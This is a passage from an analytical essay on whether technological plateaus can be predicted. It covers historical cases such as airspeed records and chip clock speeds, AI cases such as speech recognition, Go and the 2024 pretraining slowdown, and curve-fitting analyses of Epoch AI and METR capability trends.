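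The United Nations has made the same error with a falling trend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how the UN repeatedly forecast that declines in national birth rates would soon slow. Birth rates mostly kept falling at the same pace, although South Korea's may recently have levelled off.

### The airspeed record

In 1939 a German propeller aircraft, the Messerschmitt Me 209, set the official speed record, certified by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale, at 755 kilometres an hour. A British Gloster Meteor set the first official record by a jet in 1945, at 976 kilometres an hour. Faster jets raised the record until July 1976, when an American Lockheed SR-71 reached 3,529.6 kilometres an hour, a speed no crewed jet has officially beaten in the fifty years since.

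The official speed records include one change of engine, from propellers to jets, and then a plateau. The SR-71, which set the final record, had turbojets, which use a rotating compressor. At high speed, some of the air bypassed the later compressor stages and went straight to the afterburner, so the engines worked partly like ramjets, which have no rotating compressor and rely on the aircraft's own speed to compress the incoming air. Popular accounts often count ramjets as a further generation of engines in the series. Astral Codex Ten, for example, attributes the final record to them.

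A propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. Engineers foresaw this problem before it stopped progress, and the historian Edward Constant called this kind of warning a presumptive anomaly. Turbojets also have a physical limit, because the air entering them becomes extremely hot at very high speeds.

Rocket planes were already faster, however. In 1967 the experimental American X-15 reached 7,274 kilometres an hour with a pilot on board, about twice the SR-71's record. The X-15 doesn't count towards that record because a bomber carried it into the air. Rockets could have started another curve, but few customers had a use for a crewed aircraft that fast. Satellites took over much of the SR-71's spying work. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and no supersonic airliner replaced Concorde when it retired in 2003.

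### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic cycles it runs each second. Intel's fastest Pentium ran at 66 megahertz in 1993, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, nearly 58 times as fast. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 design in 2000, it expected later versions to reach 10 gigahertz. More than twenty years after the 3.8 gigahertz chip, the fastest desktop processors briefly reach just over 6 gigahertz.

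Heat caused the plateau. The power a chip uses in switching its transistors is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is the electrical capacitance being switched, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could raise the clock speed without producing much more heat from each square millimetre. By the mid-2000s they could not lower the voltage much further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. Higher clock speeds then meant hotter chips.

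Manufacturers used the extra transistors to add cores instead, which help a program only if it can divide its work among them. Roman and Bertolotti note that the performance of a single thread, a sequence of instructions run on one core, also levelled off or grew much more slowly. For programs that cannot divide their work, extra cores did not fully replace the lost growth in clock speed.

### Physical limits and missing buyers

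Even the limit on clock speed is partly economic. Hobbyists have run ordinary processors at more than 9 gigahertz, faster than commercial products run, by cooling them with liquid helium. Few people would pay for a computer that needs such cooling. Physics determines how much heat a given speed produces, but how fast manufacturers let processors run also depends on what customers will spend on cooling.

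The energy cases show the same mixture of causes. Deming cites a 1998 study by the geologist Peter McCabe of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal. Its production rose and fell in almost the symmetrical curve that Hubbert used for oil, but it fell because demand did, and much of the coal is still in the ground. Price also affects how much shale oil companies produce. Oil executives surveyed in March 2026 reported needing $63 to $69 a barrel to break even in the two largest basins of the Permian region of Texas and New Mexico. The average American oil price rose from $65 in 2025 to $84 in the first eight months of 2026, and the EIA attributes the growth in the region's production to the higher price.

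Strong demand postponed a plateau in chip-making. In 1995, Moore recalled that a typical piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968, and he expected one to cost $12 million within a couple of years. He thought this rising cost was at least as serious a problem as the difficulty of printing finer lines. Sales growth also had to slow, because on the same trend the industry's sales would equal world economic output by the middle of the twenty-first century. But demand for chips was strong enough to fund many more generations of equipment.

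A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether a better method is possible and whether anyone will pay to develop and use it. If a better method exists but has no buyers, as with rocket planes, a new use or a lower cost could end the plateau. If buyers want a better method but nobody has found one, more spending may help find it, but on no predictable schedule.

### Why these cases cannot give the odds

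If someone chooses past plateaus because of how they ended, counting the ones that were overcome doesn't show how likely the next one is to be overcome. Suppose experts have predicted a hundred plateaus. A writer who wants five examples of failed predictions can find them whether eighty of the hundred failed or only twenty, and the list will look the same.

The cases above have this problem. People remember the lithography and solar forecasts because they were so wrong, and Astral Codex Ten presents its examples as a "hall of fame" of such mistakes. Few people write about a forecaster who correctly expected a minor technology to stop improving. The two plateaus that held, in airspeed and clock speed, were found differently, since they became well known because growth stopped and not because somebody had predicted it. A success rate calculated from both lists combined would have no clear meaning.

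Hindsight makes the selection harder to notice. Henderson points out that if X-rays had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained the change as an obvious consequence of the wavelength of light. They would have used the same formula and numbers as the experts of 1977, and the limit would have looked like a law of physics.

An unbiased sample would have to start with predictions, chosen without regard to how they turned out. A researcher could collect every forecast of a plateau published in certain journals and industry plans between two dates, including forecasts about technologies now forgotten. Each forecast would need a specific measure, level and date. The researcher would also have to decide in advance what counts as overcoming a plateau, such as exceeding the predicted ceiling by 50% within ten years.

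Whether a predicted plateau counts as overcome can depend on the length of the follow-up. Hubbert's peak in American oil would have counted as a plateau that held after ten, twenty or forty years, but as overcome after 48. All the predictions therefore need the same follow-up period, and recent ones have to count as undecided. Repeated predictions about one technology also need to be grouped, or a dozen announcements of the end of optical lithography would count as twelve independent failures.

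The sample would also need a comparison group of technologies of similar age and growth for which nobody had predicted a plateau. If these levelled off just as often, the experts' warnings would have no predictive value. Sood and Tellis avoided part of the selection problem by starting from whole markets rather than famous forecasts, but they recorded how products performed, not what experts had predicted. A study of the predictions would also need figures for spending and demand, to separate methods that reached a limit from those that people stopped paying to improve.

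## Which plateaus in AI ended, and what ended them?

Speech recognition, object detection and computer Go each stalled, then improved quickly once researchers applied deep neural networks. Expert systems stalled in the 1980s and never recovered. The slowdown in pretraining that researchers and journalists reported in late 2024 is harder to judge, because overall AI progress was speeding up at the time.

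### Speech recognition

From the 1990s, researchers tested speech recognition on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. They scored systems by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reports that a good system had an error rate of 43 per cent in 1995, and that Cambridge University reached 19.3 per cent in 2000. IBM won a government evaluation in 2004 with 15.2 per cent, on a different set of recordings.

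Then progress in speech recognition slowed. Fortner's *Rest in Peas* (2010) declared that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" and that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. In IBM's figures, the plateau starts nearer to 2004. According to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, the US standards agency began a new series of tests in 2002, the year Fortner thought official testing of conversational speech had ended. IBM's 2004 result comes from that series. Fortner was right that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had moved its money elsewhere, so some of the flatness after 2004 may reflect reduced research effort.

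The systems of that period had two main parts, both of which learned from data. A hidden Markov model tracked which sounds could follow which, and Gaussian mixtures (sums of bell curves) measured how well each short slice of audio fitted each sound. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) kept the hidden Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep network. On one set of phone calls, the error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent.

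That was a cut of a third, but the starting point of 27.4 per cent was not the record. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) lists an older-style system that had reached 18.6 per cent on the same calls. That system needed 2,000 hours of training speech and several passes over each recording, whereas the deep network used 309 hours and one pass. A forecaster who followed only the best score would have seen almost no change in 2011, because the breakthrough was in how much data the method needed.

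Hinton and colleagues explain why Gaussian mixtures used data so poorly. A suitable model needs only a few numbers to describe points near the surface of a sphere, but a Gaussian mixture needs very many bell curves to cover that surface. They argue that speech has a similar hidden simplicity, because a speaker produces it by moving a few body parts, such as the tongue and lips.

Speech researchers had tried neural networks with a single hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output, around 1990 and found too little benefit to justify switching from Gaussian mixtures. In the 2012 paper's comparison on Switchboard, Gaussian mixtures had an error rate of 23.6 per cent, a network with one hidden layer had 22.4 per cent, and a network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights had 17.1 per cent. Researchers could train deep networks on enough speech only after learning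 methods improved and graphics processors made training between ten and a hundred times faster.

After that the error rate fell steadily. Several groups reached 12 to 14 per cent with fairly simple deep networks, and IBM reached 8.0 per cent in 2015. The IBM team expected systems to match human accuracy within a decade. A year later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had done so, with an error rate slightly below the 5.9 per cent they measured for professional transcribers.

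IBM disputed this. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) hired their own transcribers, the best of whom had an error rate of 5.1 per cent. Microsoft matched that figure in August 2017, as eWeek's *Microsoft Speech Recognition Tech Sets New Record* reported. However, the test favoured the machines, because 36 of its 40 speakers also appeared in the training data. On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for the best transcriber.

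The same Microsoft group later noted that the basic structures of the winning networks had been familiar long before they came to dominate the field (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2018). There was also an early sign in 2009, a year before Fortner's essay, when deep networks began to do well on TIMIT, a much smaller speech test.

### Object detection

In object detection, a system has to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. The standard test was PASCAL VOC, which covers twenty kinds of object, such as dogs, bicycles and sofas. Its score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms.

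*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) opens by stating that results on this test had plateaued. Between 2010 and 2012, researchers had made only small gains, mostly by combining existing systems. These systems relied on hand-designed features, such as counts of edge directions in each patch of an image. A learning algorithm then decided which combinations indicated a dog or a sofa.

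Their own system, R-CNN, used an existing method to propose about 2,000 regions in each photograph that might contain an object. It stretched or squeezed every region to the same size and passed it through a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that detects the same patterns anywhere in an image. The network turned each region into 4,096 numbers, which a simple classifier for each kind of object used to judge whether the region contained that object. On the 2010 version of the test, R-CNN scored 53.7, up from the previous best of 40.4.

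The comparison with a University of Amsterdam system is more informative because both systems used the same proposed regions. The Amsterdam system scored 35.1 with designed features, so most of R-CNN's advantage came from learning its features.

PASCAL VOC had too few labelled photographs to train a large network from scratch. Girshick and colleagues first trained their network to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, then fine-tuned it on the detection task, which added 8 points. The plateau therefore ended partly because somebody had collected a large dataset for a related task.

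Convolutional networks were widely used in the 1990s but then fell out of fashion. Even after one won the ImageNet contest in 2012, specialists at the contest's workshop argued about whether the result would carry over to detection. A group working at the same time as the R-CNN team trained a deep network to predict the boxes directly and scored 30.5 on the 2007 version of the test, compared with 58.5 for R-CNN. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that deep networks were no good at detection.

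### Go

Go programs improved rapidly after 2006, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that most often lead to a win. By 2012 the program Zen could beat a Japanese professional, Masaki Takemiya, if it started with four extra stones. Two years later another leading program, Crazy Stone, still needed four extra stones to beat the professional Norimoto Yoda. Two single games are weak evidence of a plateau, but they show how far the programs were from winning without a handicap. Crazy Stone's author, Rémi Coulom, told Wired in May 2014 that winning without one might take another ten years.

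It took less than two years. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but added two deep networks. DeepMind trained the first on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. The network then played against versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The second network learned from these self-played games to estimate who would win from a position. During a match, the search used the first network to choose which moves to consider and the second to help judge the positions they led to, so it could examine far fewer moves and judge them much better.

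AlphaGo also used a great deal of hardware, but that does not explain the gain, because a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and won all 100 of its games against the version that had defeated Lee.

As in speech and vision, a few people had been working on the winning approach for years. In 2008, for example, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained convolutional networks to imitate expert Go players. Coulom's estimate was a reasonable extrapolation from progress in tree search, but it was wrong because deep networks had just become good enough to combine with tree search.

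### Expert systems

Expert systems, which used hand-written rules, are the counterexample. XCON, one of the most successful, checked and completed orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers. It grew to thousands of rules, and engineers had to keep rewriting many of them as the products changed. Each new rule could also interact with the existing ones, so the work became harder as the system grew.

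Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down the common-sense knowledge that expert systems lacked. The project continued for decades after the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. His team entered more than 20 million statements, but Cyc never came close to the general competence that Lenat had hoped for, which suggests that the method was limited by more than a lack of money. Rule-based programs are still useful in narrow areas with stable rules, such as tax calculation.

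In the other cases, researchers could replace the weak part and keep much of the old system, at first including the hidden Markov model, the region proposals and the tree search. They could keep little of an expert system because its weak part, the hand-written rules, made up most of it.

### The pretraining slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller improvements from larger pretraining runs than they had hoped. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, recounts his remarks in *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, including the less-quoted one that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

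Diminishing returns had been part of the theory from the start. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that a language model's prediction error falls as a power of the computing power used to train it:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent, but costs ten times as much as the one before. Disappointing results in 2024 could mean that models were improving less than this curve predicts. They could also mean that the curve still held but the next step had become too expensive, or that companies were running out of good text. Sutskever emphasised the shortage of text in a talk that December, pointing out that there is only one internet. The companies did not publish the results that would have shown which explanation was right.

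Gary Marcus took the reports as confirmation of a prediction he had made in March 2022. His article *Deep learning is hitting a wall* had argued that the scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had, and that predicting words better was not the same as understanding them. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) cited the investor Marc Andreessen, who had described the leading models as hitting the same ceiling. It also cited Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that still made basic errors despite using 15 times the compute of its predecessor.

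By then, however, the next method was already in use. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024, two months before the reports of a plateau. Such models are trained much as AlphaGo was, first by imitating human examples and then by reinforcement learning. The method also had precursors in language models. In 2022, for example, researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer.

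Marcus doubted this would be enough. He noted that every company was demonstrating the new models on mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate and check huge numbers of problems. He did not expect the gains to extend to messier tasks.

Marcus's 2022 warning about the scaling laws was sensible, and the reports of 2024 are consistent with it. The bigger claim in his article's title has turned out to be wrong. GPT-4 appeared a year after the article, and reasoning models followed. Both are deep learning systems, so AI got past the supposed wall with a new training stage and without the deeper change he thought necessary.

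### Epoch AI's break in trend

The best public evidence about what happened to overall progress comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D, and a number α for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones:

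expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best match all the known scores. After strong models saturate one benchmark, harder ones still separate them, so the index has no maximum. Its units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 that set a record on release. They fitted a straight line to these records, then a line with one bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The line fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

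A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analysts compared them using two standard measures that penalise the extra complexity. Both favoured the bend, by factors of about 13 and 6. When the analysts repeated this on 2,000 random resamplings of the records, the first measure favoured the bend 90 per cent of the time and the second about 80 per cent. This is fairly good evidence that progress sped up, but the size and date of the speed-up are uncertain, with 90 per cent intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

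That whole interval comes before o1-preview. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same problem for METR's time-horizon measure. The faster trend in time horizons seems to begin in early 2024, and several models without special training in reasoning already fit it.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the fitted line's two halves have to meet at the bend, so the line cannot jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump in September 2024, the best-fitting bent line would start climbing some months earlier.

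Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removed this restriction. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not prove a sharp break.

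The fourth measure, based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover mathematics and programming, which somewhat supports Marcus's suspicion that the gains are concentrated where answers are easy to check.

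In an update using data from September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, so the first reasoning models brought a gain equal to about nine months of progress at the rate for other models.

But the figure of 6 points averages two very different years. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record was still 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Over the next twelve months, the best score by a model without reasoning training rose 11 points to 137.6. The scores of early models are uncertain by several points, so there may have been somewhat more progress in the first year than these figures show. Even so, the index shows a pause in 2023. In 2024, while the press was reporting a plateau, it shows fast progress, even among models without reasoning training. Reasoning training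 probably added to a recovery that had already begun.

### What became of pretraining

The reports of disappointing pretraining runs are compatible with ordinary models improving quickly in 2024, because most of that improvement did not come from making models bigger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a mid-sized model that cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It set a record in June 2024 and beat Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in Anthropic's previous generation.

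OpenAI tested the value of size more directly in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. It presented larger pretraining and reasoning as complementary ways forward. Making the model larger improved results. On the index, GPT-4.5 scored about 9 points above GPT-4o, its main predecessor, but 5 points below o1, which had come out two months earlier. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service because the new GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance at much lower cost. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 have almost the same score on the index.

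The Grok models allow a rough comparison of the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Grok 3 scored 8 points above Grok 2, with 15 times the compute by Musk's account. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored another 8 points higher. Epoch AI infers from xAI's launch presentation that Grok 4 had the same pretraining as Grok 3, and that the added reinforcement learning at most doubled the total training compute. This increase therefore brought as large a gain as the earlier fifteenfold one. The comparison favors reinforcement learning, since Grok 4 also uses more computation on each question.

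Companies did not give up on pretraining, though. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 7 points above the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the release, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited improvements in both pretraining and later training and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Google did not publish how much each stage contributed.

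In December 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledged that DeepSeek-V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading American models. It attributed the gap to using less pretraining compute, which it planned to increase. DeepSeek-V4, released the following April, was trained on more than 32 trillion word fragments, over twice as many as DeepSeek-V3. Meta launched Muse Spark that same month and reported that its rebuilt pretraining process could match an earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

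These statements describe a method that still improves, but no longer mainly by being scaled up. Sutskever was right that simply enlarging pretraining had stopped being the best use of a company's next dollar, but that doesn't necessarily mean pretraining had reached a ceiling. Reinforcement learning has its own limits and works best on a model that already solves some of the problems, so better pretraining also makes reinforcement learning more productive.

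### The five cases compared

| Case | Length of the plateau | Main cause | What ended it | Did the successor already exist? | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | About 7 years (2004–2011) | Gaussian mixtures used data poorly; funding fell | Deep networks, trained on graphics processors | Yes, as shallow networks since about 1990 | Architecture |
| Object detection | About 3 years (2010–2013) | Features designed by hand | Convolutional networks first trained on ImageNet | Yes, since the 1980s | Architecture and training stage; for the features, also principle |
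| Go | About 3 years (2012–2015) | Search judged positions poorly | Deep networks combined with search and self-play | Yes, in small experiments | Architecture and training stage |
| Expert systems | Permanent, from the late 1980s | Rules were costly to write and maintain | Nothing; learning replaced the method | Yes, neural networks since the 1950s | Principle of learning |
| Pretraining | Disputed; the index was flat in 2023, not late 2024 | Rising cost and probably a shortage of text | Better data and methods, then reasoning models | Yes, since at least 2022 | Training stage |

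In all five cases the successor already existed, usually as an approach that a few researchers were pursuing with mediocre results. Its arrival depended on computing power and data at least as much as on a new idea. A forecaster facing a plateau should therefore look for approaches that do well on small tests, or that need much less data than the leading method, even if they hold no records. This is a weak guide, because most minority approaches, like Cyc, never win.

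People who diagnosed these plateaus at the time often misjudged how large a change was needed. In 2009, according to Fortner's essay, leading speech researchers proposed studying how the human brain processes language and building systems that imitate it. Fortner concluded that computers would need something like real intelligence before they could recognise speech. Two years later, replacing one component with a deeper network was enough to restart progress. Marcus similarly overestimated the change that language models needed. Lenat underestimated what expert systems needed, because he thought they lacked enough rules when the problem was that people had to write them.

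## Can a plateau be seen in the curve before it arrives?

A plateau is usually hard to predict from past progress. Until growth is about halfway to its ceiling, curves with very different ceilings look almost the same, and measurement errors hide the small differences between them. In February 2026 three researchers nevertheless fitted an S-curve to the best-known measure of AI progress and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed. Newer models soon exceeded the ceiling implied by that curve.

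### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

A logistic curve divides its ceiling L by 1 + exp(−k(t − m)), where k is the steepness and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 hardly changes the result. That leaves

y(t) ≈ L · exp(−km) · exp(kt)

Well before its midpoint, a logistic curve with ceiling L, steepness k and midpoint m is nearly an ordinary exponential. Early data can determine k and the product L · exp(−km), but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling has no visible effect on the early curve if the midpoint also moves later by ln 2 / k, which is one doubling time. For a quantity that doubles every four months, a curve with its midpoint in January has nearly the same early history as one with twice the ceiling and its midpoint in May. Even a ceiling a thousand times higher would fit the same early data if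 the midpoint were about 40 months later.

A logistic curve separates slowly from the exponential it resembles early on. The percentage gap between them always equals the percentage of the ceiling the logistic curve has reached. It is 10 per cent below the exponential at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 per cent below at the midpoint. Its growth rate falls by the same percentages, so at a tenth of the ceiling, a doubling time that started at four months has lengthened by only about two weeks.

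The table shows two hypothetical time horizons that both start out doubling every four months, one with a ceiling of 100 hours and the other with a ceiling of 10,000 hours.

| Months from now | Horizon with a ceiling of 100 hours | Horizon with a ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| −4 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.2 | 22.2 |
| 8 | 30.8 | 44.2 |
| 12 | 47.1 | 88.1 |
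| 24 | 87.7 | 664 |

Real estimates of time horizons are much too rough to detect a 10 per cent difference. In January 2026, the published estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The imaginary curves differ by a factor of about two only after a year, when the lower one is almost at its midpoint. Combining estimates from several models only partly reduces the error, because the models all attempt the same tasks.

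### How accurate are fitted ceilings?

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) generated data from logistic curves with known ceilings, added errors, and fitted about 35,000 curves to the simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10 per cent, the fitted ceiling was within 20 per cent of the true one at a confidence level of 90 per cent.

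This is a good result for forecasters whose data already reach the curve's midpoint. Those who want an early warning have less data than that, and they can't tell where the midpoint is without knowing the ceiling. The simulated data also came from true logistic curves, whereas a forecaster has to guess the shape.

Theodore Modis, who co-wrote the study, had made at least 15,000 further fits to real data by the time he published *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007). He warned that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low because they make the curve flatten as early as the data allow, and that noisier data make this bias worse. His remedy was to fit each series several times, with different weights on the data points, and keep the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 per cent too low ten years later.

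A forecast can depend more on which quantity is fitted than on how the curve is fitted. Modis fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue, adjusted for inflation, and another to its total revenue since the company began, and the two gave very different forecasts. He preferred the second, which assumes that the company's revenue will eventually fall, and thought Microsoft might already have earned half of its lifetime total. Its quarterly revenue has since more than tripled after inflation. Modis had made an exception in case Microsoft underwent a major change, and its move into cloud computing arguably was one. But that exception meant almost no result could have proved the forecast wrong.

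### A bend may lead to slower growth instead of a peak

Epidemics have a much better understood mechanism than AI progress, and their turning points are still hard to predict. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, studied this using Spain's first wave of COVID-19. In their model, infected people pass on the virus at a rate β and stop being infectious, by recovering or dying, at a rate g. Lockdown moves people into confinement at a rate q, and some leave it again at a rate p. While infections are still rare compared with the population, the growth rate of cases changes as follows:

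before lockdown: β − g

after lockdown takes full effect: β · p/(p + q) − g

If the second rate is negative, cases peak and fall, but if it is positive, they keep growing exponentially at a slower rate. The curve bends either way, so an observer can't tell from the bend alone which outcome is coming.

With the median values that the researchers estimated for Spain (β = 0.425 a day, g = 0.021, p = 0.007 and q = 0.062), cases in the model double every 1.7 days at first and about every 31 days later. An observer would see growth collapse, but cases in the model don't peak until the virus starts to run out of people to infect.

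Using data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26 per cent chance that Spain's lockdown would bring COVID-19 cases to a peak. Their 95 per cent range of forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. But Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, which changed the conditions the forecast assumed, so the peak doesn't prove the estimate wrong.

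Better data would not have solved the problem. The researchers used their own model to generate complete, error-free case data, with parameter values under which lockdown fails. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of that data, it still produced a wide range of predictions, including a 3 per cent chance that lockdown succeeds. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

A slowdown in AI could similarly be a change from fast exponential growth to slower exponential growth. Time horizons that doubled every four months might go back to doubling every seven, for example, without approaching any ceiling. Someone who fits a logistic curve to such a slowdown will always predict a plateau, because a logistic curve's growth rate falls only as the curve approaches its ceiling.

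### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, produces the time-horizon record that forecasters argue about most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An AI system then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits this formula to its successes and failures:

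p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the system's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human expert, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. (This β is unrelated to the one in the epidemic model.) When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half.

This formula is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one system's success rate changes with task length and doesn't imply that progress over time is logistic. A system with a two-hour horizon also doesn't necessarily have an even chance of completing each two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded at about a third on every attempt, failed at another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

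METR then plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In its first paper, from March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table shows how the doubling time changed.

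| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks (days) | Doubling time with the new tasks (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR did not retest the oldest models, so the top row uses their original scores in both columns. In the other rows the new tasks give faster growth, largely because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes. Long tasks are a particular weakness, because METR had timed people on only five of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements, so the corrected data would not give exactly these doubling times.

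The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models' horizons passed through this easier range between late 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth that METR found since 2024 may come from the scale. By the same reasoning, an equally fast rise beyond 30 minutes represents more progress than it seems to.

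METR fits an exponential instead of a logistic curve over time because it has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and because small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve. The algebra above confirms the second point. It makes the fitted ceiling meaningless, but it doesn't make the logistic curve the poor fit METR calls it, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling matches the data as well as an exponential does. METR's exponential describes the growth so far and contains no evidence about how long it will last.

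### The argument that the midpoint had passed

METR's original paper mentioned that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) tried to repeat this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and got the opposite result. They fitted a single sigmoid (another name for this kind of S-curve) to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

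They did not publish the ceiling as a number, but it is easy to estimate because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes at its inflection point in June and level off at roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours.

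Ge and colleagues also offered an explanation. In their view, scaling drove progress in the early years until it became too expensive, and then reasoning took over. They expressed this as a product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is what a model can do without reasoning, and "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it or have it switched off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. When both follow S-curves, the best fit puts the inflection point for base capability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after the first reasoning model came out, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. Progress would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived.

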